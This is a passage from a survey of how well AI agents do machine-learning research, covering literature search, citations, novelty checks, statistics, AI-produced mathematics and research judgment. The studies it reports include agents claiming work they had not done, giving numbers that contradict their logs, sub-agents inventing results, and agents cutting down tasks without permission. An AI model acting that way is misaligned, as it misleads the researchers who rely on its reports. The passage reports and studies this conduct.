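The main score also depends on the order of the papers. Each correct paper has a value *g* for its importance, and a paper in place *j* adds *g* / log₂(*j* + 1) to the total, so third place counts half as much as first. Dividing the total by that of an ideal list gives a score between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.284. The best possible list from all the papers its searches found would have scored 0.480, and the papers it submitted would have scored 0.386 in the best order. The agent lost 0.520 because its searches missed correct papers, 0.094 because it left out papers it had found, and 0.102 because it ordered its list poorly.

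More searching did not fix this. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash made 35 tool calls per problem, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 5, but scored 0.151. A useful paper may share no vocabulary with the problem. For example, a researcher trying to repair the windowed model's recall might need a paper on an older kind of network that never mentions attention. To search for it, she has to guess what a solution could look like, which depends on how much machine learning she already knows.

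The 21.5% may understate the agents' ability, because an agent that found a different good route to a solution would get no credit. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) also shows that researchers regularly cite papers for reasons other than their topic, such as to credit software. Ding and colleagues compared only AI agents, so we don't know how well a human expert would have done.

### Invented and overstated citations

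When Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for recent literature without giving it a search tool, 78–90% of the papers it cited did not exist. Retrieval largely prevents this because each reference points to a passage the system has found, but the passage may not support the claim. Asai and colleagues measured citation support with another F1 score, which combines the share of citations that support their sentence with the share of claims that have proper support. On the computer-science questions, OpenScholar scored 39.5 out of 100 with GPT-4o and 47.9 with the small model.

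It is harder to notice when a system cites a real, relevant paper but overstates its findings. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. One question was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had substantially studied this, but the paper it cited covered other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

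Zyskind found that, for 40 questions from newly accepted papers, the models claimed 43 times that a paper answered a question completely or in all but one important respect, and 34 of those claims were wrong. But when the models checked each paper separately, usually with its full text, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. They could evidently read the papers well enough, but their ordinary answers did not reflect this.

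Sometimes the reader needs mathematics to notice the missing condition. Suppose a paper reports that windowed attention "matches" full attention. If the comparison used only the average loss, the windowed model in the attention project would count as a match, despite its poor recall. A search tool can return the sentence and cite it correctly, but only a reader who knows how little the average loss reveals about recall can see what is wrong with it.

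### Telling a new idea from a published one

A novelty check depends on finding the closest papers and reading them accurately. Zyskind took his 40 questions from papers that appeared after the models were trained, and excluded those papers from the search. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time. More often, it acknowledged that the question was open but described most of it as already done in related work. All six models had a gap between their yes-or-no and ordinary answers, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

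Since all 40 questions were open, a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Zyskind therefore also used a mixed set, made partly by altering questions from published papers, and Astra's accuracy on that set was 96%. When the paper that answered a question was available, 88–100% of the models' ordinary answers stated that the question had already been answered.

The hedging seems to come largely from closely related work. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that only shared the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. He also corrected most of the hedging without a better model, by putting Astra's yes-or-no judgment and its separate check of the closest paper into a fixed template. The share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%.

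AI models labelled the answers and graded the papers in this study, and other AI models played the researchers who read the advice. These simulated researchers almost never recommended dropping a project but often recommended explaining how it differed from earlier work. Nobody has yet shown that such answers make real researchers abandon good questions.

Models made different errors in other tests. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models rated the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 5 after seeing related work. They mostly gave 3s and 4s, and none correctly identified any idea in the lowest category. However, the ideas came from 2022 and 2023 conference submissions, and Zyskind found that current models recognise many of them, especially those that reviewers rated most novel. Zyskind also mentions a case from *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) in which a model dismissed a new combination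 of ideas because it found the components in separate papers.

### Dedicated systems against general agents

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) compared systems built for particular research tasks with general agents, mostly using the same collection of papers. The general agent in the table is GPT-5 with a simple scaffold.

| Task | Dedicated system | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding computer-science papers | Asta Paper Finder: 39.7 | 26.4 |
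| Writing long answers with citations | Asta Scholar QA: 87.7 | 79.8 |
| Answering biology questions from full papers | FutureHouse Falcon: 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Running experiments from unfamiliar research code | Asta Code: 16.3 | 41.1 |

The dedicated systems did best at finding and citing papers. Paper Finder used GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, which are older and weaker than GPT-5, and cost about a seventh as much per question, so a good search procedure can make up for a weaker model. Scholar QA's lead came mainly from the citation part of the score. The research institute Ai2 built both the benchmark and the Asta systems, which is a reason for some caution. Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), the original announcement, notes that a later correction to the search instructions raised the general agents' scores. The figures in the table already include this correction.

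The general agent did better on the tasks that require understanding a whole paper or program. Its lead on the biology questions is uncertain, because there were only 75 of them, but its lead on research code is well outside the margin of error. These results are from 2025, and agents have since become much better at rerunning published code.

The dedicated systems have narrow goals and procedures but use general-purpose models, so their results don't show that narrow training beats broad training. Even OpenScholar's small model started as Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1, and half of its additional training data came from outside science. The small model beat GPT-4o on a set of questions in 2024. A year later, on a successor to that set, it scored 58.0 and the GPT-5 agent scored 79.8, although the small model cost about a hundredth as much to run.

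The best evidence for narrow training comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on examples of successful literature searches. Its score on new problems rose from 0.082 to 0.166, which matched GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model overall, but was still well below Claude Opus 5. Training on literature search alone can therefore make a model a good deal better at it, at least if the model already has broad general training.

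### Code, logs and plots

Finding the right text is a smaller part of the work with code. The mask in the attention project should let the token at position *i* attend to the token at position *j* only if 0 ≤ *i* − *j* < 256. A faulty mask might use |*i* − *j*| < 256 instead. A search for "mask" would find either line, and both contain the right number, so the reader has to work out that the faulty condition also holds for later tokens, where *j* is greater than *i*.

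Logs and plots require even more outside knowledge because they are mostly unexplained numbers. A loss of 3.21 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^3.21, or about 25, equally likely tokens. If the faulty model's loss was 0.5, the equivalent number of tokens was below two, which is implausible for a small model on ordinary text, but the log would record that loss like any other.

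Published tests provide less evidence about this kind of reading than about literature search. The Kaggle agents ignored their own data analysis, and GPT-6 Astra accepted a photonic device that blocked most of the light. These cases suggest that agents can produce an informative number and then fail to act on it. The researcher could have used a literature system to find out what loss to expect from a model of that size, but only once she was suspicious enough to ask.

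## Mathematics and statistics in machine-learning research

Most of the mathematics in machine-learning research consists of short calculations with well-known formulas, like the one that turned a loss of 3.21 into 25 equally likely tokens. A minority of researchers also prove new theorems about how networks learn. AI systems have improved at proofs very quickly since 2025, but a typical project depends much more on the short calculations and on knowing which ones to do.

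### Everyday calculations

During training, a program repeatedly works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The last step of a language model is a simple case. The model gives each possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). If the next token is in fact token *k*, the loss is

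−log *p*ₖ = −*z*ₖ + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Differentiating the last term with respect to *z*ᵢ gives *p*ᵢ, and the term −*z*ₖ adds −1 for the correct token only. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the gradient is 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so training raises the second score and lowers the other two. Software derives most gradients automatically, but researchers still derive them by hand when they invent a new objective (the quantity that training tries to lower or raise) or write their own kernel.

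Before a long run, researchers also estimate how much time and memory it will need. Training a network with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about three and a half days on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A common training method needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, so seven billion weights need 112 gigabytes and won't fit on a processor with 80 gigabytes.

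Fitting a scaling law takes more care. Suppose models with 10, 20 and 40 million weights reach losses of 4.00, 3.70 and 3.46. The second drop is 0.8 times the first. If the drop keeps shrinking by that factor with each doubling, the loss approaches a floor of 2.50, and a model with 640 million weights should reach about 2.89. But if the third run had ended at 3.48, which random variation could cause, the same calculation would give a floor of 2.88 and a prediction of 3.05. Three small runs are therefore a poor basis for an expensive decision, even when the arithmetic is correct.

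### How many runs a comparison needs

A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose a researcher compares two training recipes on a benchmark, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

With *n* runs of each recipe, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is σ√(2/*n*). She counts a gap as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because equally good recipes produce such a gap only 5% of the time. She also wants an 80% chance of passing this threshold if the true difference is δ. The measured gap varies around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

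δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/*n*), and therefore *n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

She needs 16 runs of each recipe (15.7 rounded up) to detect a difference of 0.5 points, and 4 runs of each (3.9 rounded up) to detect a difference of 1 point. The attention project was similar to the second case, since its gap of 0.02 was twice its standard deviation.

The formula uses a normal approximation and assumes σ is known. If she has to estimate σ from the same few runs, she should use Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty. With four runs of each recipe, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors, and her chance of detecting a 1-point difference falls to about 65%. She would need six runs of each to exceed 80%. The correction is less important in larger samples. For example, when the formula gives 16 runs, she would need 17.

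Many researchers can afford only one run of each recipe. The table shows how often that would mislead her, again with the normal approximation.

| Runs per recipe | Standard error of the gap | Equally good recipes differ by more than 0.5 points | A recipe that is 0.5 points better comes out behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 48% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 16% | 8% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With one run each, she can't estimate σ from her own data. Even if she knew it from earlier work, a gap would have to exceed 1.39 points to be statistically significant, so a true difference of 0.5 would pass the test only if the measured gap were almost three times that size.

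The problem gets worse with many attempts. If an agent tries 20 equally good recipes with one seed each, luck alone will make the best score about 0.9 points too high on average. An agent that keeps whichever recipe scores highest will mistake this for progress unless it reruns that recipe with new seeds.

### From calculation to proof

A calculation gives the answer for one case, while a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. The researcher in the attention project estimated that information could travel about 3,000 tokens through twelve layers. She could prove more generally that after *L* layers, a token can't depend on anything more than 255*L* places back, as long as only attention mixes the tokens.

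Before any layers, each token depends only on itself, so the limit of 255*L* places back holds for *L* = 0. Suppose it holds after *L* layers. The next layer combines tokens up to 255 places back, each of which depends on tokens at most 255*L* places before it. The new limit is therefore 255*L* + 255, or 255(*L* + 1), so by induction the limit holds for any number of layers.

For twelve layers, the limit is 3,060 tokens whatever the weights are. No number of training runs could establish this. The proof takes a few lines, but researchers in theory try to prove much harder things, such as how many training examples a network needs to do well on new ones.

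### How fast AI has improved at mathematics

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the list didn't know about. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

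AI models have improved quickly on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Tier 4, the hardest set, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which left 43 in Tier 4. The corrections probably account for only a small part of the rise.

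Research-level proofs are harder to score. OpenAI tried the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians set from their own research. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A few months later, an internal version of Astra produced ten results on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

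On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6% of them. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

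Larger claims followed in November, including one that a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), researchers have since verified the proof.

### Checking the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The share was the same in October. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts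 to be correct or fixable, and some to contain serious errors.

In early December, OpenAI's repository still carried a warning that results without a Lean proof might have problems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. More than half of the October results therefore depended on human readers for checking, and those readers found many of the texts hard to follow.

People also have to check that the statement in the Lean code matches the one in the paper, because the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a mismatch in OpenAI's collection, where the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object and the Lean version drops the requirement. A group at Cambridge found a larger mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach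 to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, although the group's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks it reflects a solution.

Such mismatches are common even in careful work by people. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations.

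AI can also help check written proofs. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The main conclusions still held after the preprints were revised.

### What new theorems do for machine learning

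Very little of this mathematics is immediately useful for training networks. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

A later result on matrix multiplication looks more relevant, because neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The textbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns each. In November, OpenAI published a proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that any practical benefit depends on how well the method runs on real hardware.

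The exponent describes only how the work grows with *n*, not the constant factor. For *n* = 4,096, *n*³ is 512 times as large as *n*^(9/4). A method that needed 1,000 × *n*^(9/4) steps would therefore be about half as fast as the textbook *n*³ method at this size, despite its smaller exponent. Mathematicians have known methods with exponents below 2.4 for decades, but nobody trains networks with them because their constant factors are far too large.

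For now, machine-learning researchers are more likely to benefit from models that can prove research-level results than from the theorems those models prove. Such a model should also be able to derive a gradient, find the error in a proof or choose a statistical test when asked.

### pAI/MSc: a system for machine-learning theory

In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system meant to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine-learning theory. Their goal is for the researcher to intervene at most ten times. They estimate that the same work often takes about a thousand prompts with ordinary agents, if it succeeds at all.

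The system has 23 specialised agents, which run on general-purpose models. Three of them first debate the research plan, with one arguing for practical relevance, another for rigorous and new mathematics, and the third for a clear story. A literature agent then assumes that the main claim is already known and looks for evidence of this.

Separate groups of agents work on the theory and the experiments. The theory agents propose claims, try to prove them, check the proofs and test the claims numerically. In an optional mode, they try several proof strategies in parallel and rank them by a weighted score. The model's estimate of how promising a strategy is counts for 40%, and the number of later claims it would unblock counts for 25%. The rest depends on cost, the length of the chain of attempts and how much the strategy differs from others. If the theory and experiments are incomplete or contradict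 each other, the system sends the work back. An internal reviewer gives the draft a low score if a formal claim has neither a proof sketch nor a record of checks, however well written the draft is.

A run with the mathematical agents typically costs $20 to $60, and the most elaborate version costs $200 to $600. Abdelmoneum and colleagues give no success rate and no comparison with a single agent, and they call a proper evaluation the next milestone. Nobody has therefore shown yet that the system can meet the goal of ten interventions. They also say that the system can check whether the required files exist but can't guarantee that the science in them is correct.

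They observed that when the theory and experiment agents shared all their context, the agents adopted the same framing and missed the same problems. The papers were better when the two groups exchanged information only at fixed points. This is an impression from building the system, but it suggests that keeping all the context in one place can have drawbacks.

A simpler design gives an ordinary coding agent written rules, such as changing only one variable per experiment. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) used this design for both mathematics and machine learning in *The Agentic Researcher*, and their longest session ran for over 20 hours without help. They too leave the final check of a proof to the researcher.

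### Choosing what to calculate or prove

Each FrontierMath problem has a precisely defined goal, and a program can compare the answer with the correct one. This makes the problems convenient for reinforcement learning, since a computer can grade huge numbers of attempts. Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that theory research lacks a comparable score, because there is no quick way to measure whether a result is new, correct and valuable in the long run.

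The seed calculation has the same limitation. The formula gives 16 runs for a difference of 0.5 points, and any current model can work this out. But if the researcher spent a week tuning one recipe and none on the other, 16 runs of each would precisely measure an unfair comparison. The standard deviation between seeds doesn't include this error, so she has to notice it herself. In the attention project, the proof that information can't travel more than 3,060 tokens is correct, yet the windowed model usually failed to recall a fact only 2,000 tokens back. To predict that failure, she would have needed to know how well the layers learn to pass a fact along, which is much harder to derive.

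Mathematicians disagree about the right statement too. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes several of the forces between particles, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Five physicists convened by OpenAI judged that the Lean proof matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem accepts only if the solver also proves further properties. Checking the proof by computer doesn't settle whether it proves the right statement.

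A model can also prove something important without anyone pointing it out at first. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication used an intermediate result about the size of circuits that check a list for duplicates. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that this step would solve a problem open since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks the step may matter more than the paper's main theorem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* quotes no one from OpenAI who had recognised its importance before publication. The step had still not been independently verified in December.

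## Judgment: choosing questions, interpreting results and knowing when to stop

A correct proof or a well-run experiment can still be a waste of time if nobody needed the answer. Research judgment is hard to test as a whole because a good choice may take years to prove useful. It is easier to test if we divide it into smaller decisions that leave evidence an observer can check.

| Decision | In the attention project | What an observer can check |
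|---|---|---|
| Picking a question | Studying windows instead of something else | Whether other researchers use the answer |
| Predicting which idea will work | Expecting the window to do little harm | Whether the results match the forecast |
| Choosing the next experiment | Adding the recall test | Whether it rules out any explanations |
| Blaming the idea or the code | Suspecting a bug when the loss was too low | Whether there was a bug |
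| Abandoning a dead end | Dropping windows, or trying a mixture of layers | How long work continues after an approach has failed |
| Knowing what is publishable | Deciding whether ten runs and two measures are enough | Whether experts in the subject agree |

When a benchmark has a fixed score, its designers have already made most of these decisions. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences to see whether reviewers accept them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why this is a weak test. When NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

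### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent a central question from each of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

One question was whether developers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, even though nobody yet knew the right answers for that data, and stay silent when the data changed in a harmless way.

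Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had five days, which the researchers later extended to six. Each also had $3,000 for model use, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts, and the agents could also send them to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The engineering was not the problem, as the agents searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

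The agents made mistakes when tests did not support those hypotheses. In the project on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real changes.

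Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the agents' logs. The agents had poor judgment about how much evidence a good paper needs. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them after weak results. They tried their most ambitious idea first, so the one they were left with was their least interesting. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

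The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, but they needed a better experiment. They seemed to give minor and fatal criticisms about the same weight.

The agents also didn't backtrack far enough. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than four days left but spent them on a paper about why the approaches had failed. It could have started a fresh copy of the model with no record of these failures, but it rarely used copies this way.

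The agents managed their resources badly, spending less than half of the money for the model. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. They also lost track of instructions as the days went by. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The agents did not cheat in any significant way. They dropped their initial claims, which would have made attractive papers, when the evidence contradicted them. Copies of the model working on parts of a project invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent noticed each time.

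To see whether the model or the scaffold caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were also too small, and it made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

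The sample is very small, with two questions and five runs, including two early trials. The graders, several of whom are coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

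The team surveyed twelve collaborators before the experiment. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of writing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The study is therefore better evidence about which parts of research are hard for agents than about how often they fail.

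### Newer models on open scientific problems

A larger study suggests that stronger models have not solved the problem. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics and machine learning for science. The scientists also listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet, which the agents could read before they started. About half of the problems had no single number to improve, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

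Nine agents wrote a paper on each problem, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Lee and colleagues found that 114 of them failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done, described methods that did not match the code or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 and the other six agents on none.

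One of those six used Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had behaved honestly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The standards differed, since a single mismatch between a paper and its code was enough to fail. The earlier agents were also told to double-check their copies' work. An agent's honesty may therefore depend a good deal on how its scaffold checks the work.

Astra's lead shows that newer models can be much better at reporting their own work accurately. But the scientists also wanted papers that established something, and Astra failed there too. Lee and colleagues noticed that agents often checked their own work too leniently, backtracked too little and cut down the task without permission. A paper had to pass every item on the scientists' lists to succeed. Lee and colleagues also used a looser grading that required only 90% of the items for each condition. Both gradings are weakened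 by the fact that Astra graded all the papers, including its own.

### A bad idea or a bad implementation

When an experiment fails, the researcher has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the code didn't test it properly. The same uncertainty affects studies of agents that do research, because an agent may fail when it has a good idea but can't implement it.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods that served as baselines. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the best baseline. With GPT-5, it succeeded in 1 of 15 runs. In that run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, the agent scored 0.589 on one measure, higher than the published method's 0.463. On a second measure, the agent's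 best score was still below the baseline's.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the main idea of the published method, without code or settings. Its average score rose from 39% to 53% of the published methods' scores, though there were too few runs to say how much of this was luck. The agent still didn't beat the baselines, which suggests that choosing the idea wasn't the only obstacle. In one task, a program meant to generate extra training examples never produced any, and the agent's score was less than 2% of the published one. Somebody who saw only the score might have blamed the idea, which was known to work.

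Agents also misread signs that an experiment had stopped. In one run with Claude Opus 4.5, the log of a training job stopped updating at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the last timestamp had not changed. It guessed that the computer was holding back some output and kept waiting for a program that had crashed.

The agents' own ideas were also very similar to one another. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs of a task on learning new categories without forgetting old ones. Every method combined small add-on sets of weights with a penalty for changing important weights, although the agents gave their methods different names. The task description left the approach open, but the agents tended to stay close to the baselines in the code they received.

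These results come from models released in 2025. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had far less trouble with engineering, so poor implementation probably explains less of their failure.

A research idea can look better before anyone tries it than after. In one experiment, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either a person or the model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then judged the papers. Scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

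Both the model and the expert reviewers had therefore overestimated the model's ideas. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current models. The result still casts doubt on any test that scores ideas without trying them. Researchers have since fine-tuned models to predict which ideas will work, using the results of real experiments as the right answers.

### Choosing the next step

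Most decisions in a project are smaller than the choice of an idea. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make some of these decisions, using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the solution. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

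Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so these numbers don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. Suppose two equally good researchers each suggest a next step, and we keep only the cases in which the first one's step turned out badly. The second would win well over half of them. Opus 4.5's score of 51% therefore suggests that it was still behind the researchers.

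Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share *q* of all steps were detours and the rest were strong, a model with these two success rates would win

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of all comparisons. This reaches 50% only when *q* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in two out of three steps for the model to draw level. The calculation is rough, since many real steps are neither detours nor especially strong, and a suggestion that doesn't win may be just as good. The second set of moments also favours the human for the same reason that the first favours the model.

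The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because the same kind of selection applied to both models. With 129 moments, the rise is about twice its standard error, so it is probably more than chance. A judge from the same family of models might still be biased toward Claude's phrasing, although the 20% result shows that it doesn't always favor the model. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so some of the winning ones might also have led to detours.

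### Why one agent kept to safe changes

A researcher loses a few hours to a detour, but an agent that never takes a risk can waste weeks. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks. The agent had to design an image-recognition network in which attention relates channels, the different features the network computes, instead of different parts of the image. People wrote the instructions and decided when to start a new phase, while the agent chose the experiments.

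The agent raised accuracy on a small set of images from 69.7% to 96.6%, and the first change it kept produced about four-fifths of this gain. Progress had almost stopped by the fourteenth experiment. Only 6 of the next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent went on proposing small changes to the settings and did not recognise that it had run out of useful ones.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to a rule they had imposed. After each experiment, the agent kept the change only if accuracy improved. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, another lowers it by 0.2, and the two together raise it by a full point. The agent would test and discard each one separately and never discover that they work together. It also had no way to develop two different designs side by side.

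When Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to the literature, allowed it to change more of the code and asked it for new mechanisms, the share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. They made all three changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

But the rule is only part of the explanation. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also relied mostly on well-known papers. In the last phase, it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different design and then proposed another variation on the current one. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such rule and still settled too early, which also suggests that the models are part of the problem.

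The instructions had suggested repeating experiments with different seeds, but the agent never proposed this on its own. Some of the changes it kept may therefore have scored well by luck. Safdar and Saadeldin studied a single agent on a single problem and had no human researcher for comparison, so their division of the blame is a hypothesis, which anyone could test by giving the same agent a different rule.

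### Can models learn research judgment?

Some people think researchers acquire judgment by working on projects for years and seeing which ones succeed. On this view, models lack the experience they need because they are trained on text about research and don't learn from the results of their own choices. Others think judgment is a form of prediction, since choosing an experiment means guessing what it will show and how useful that would be. Models may get better at such guesses with more training, as they have at many other skills.

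Anthropic leans towards the second view. It suggests that research taste may be an ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also considers that more computing power and data might not produce good judgment, in which case progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the current design of language models. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has continued to improve.

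The rise in its next-step comparison supports the prediction view, at least for small decisions. The study by Kirgis and colleagues also gives it some support, because early trials without extended reasoning produced much worse papers. In the main runs, the AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the experts considered serious, so the models could recognise some bad research even when they couldn't improve it. If such reviews were reliable, developers could use them as a score for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

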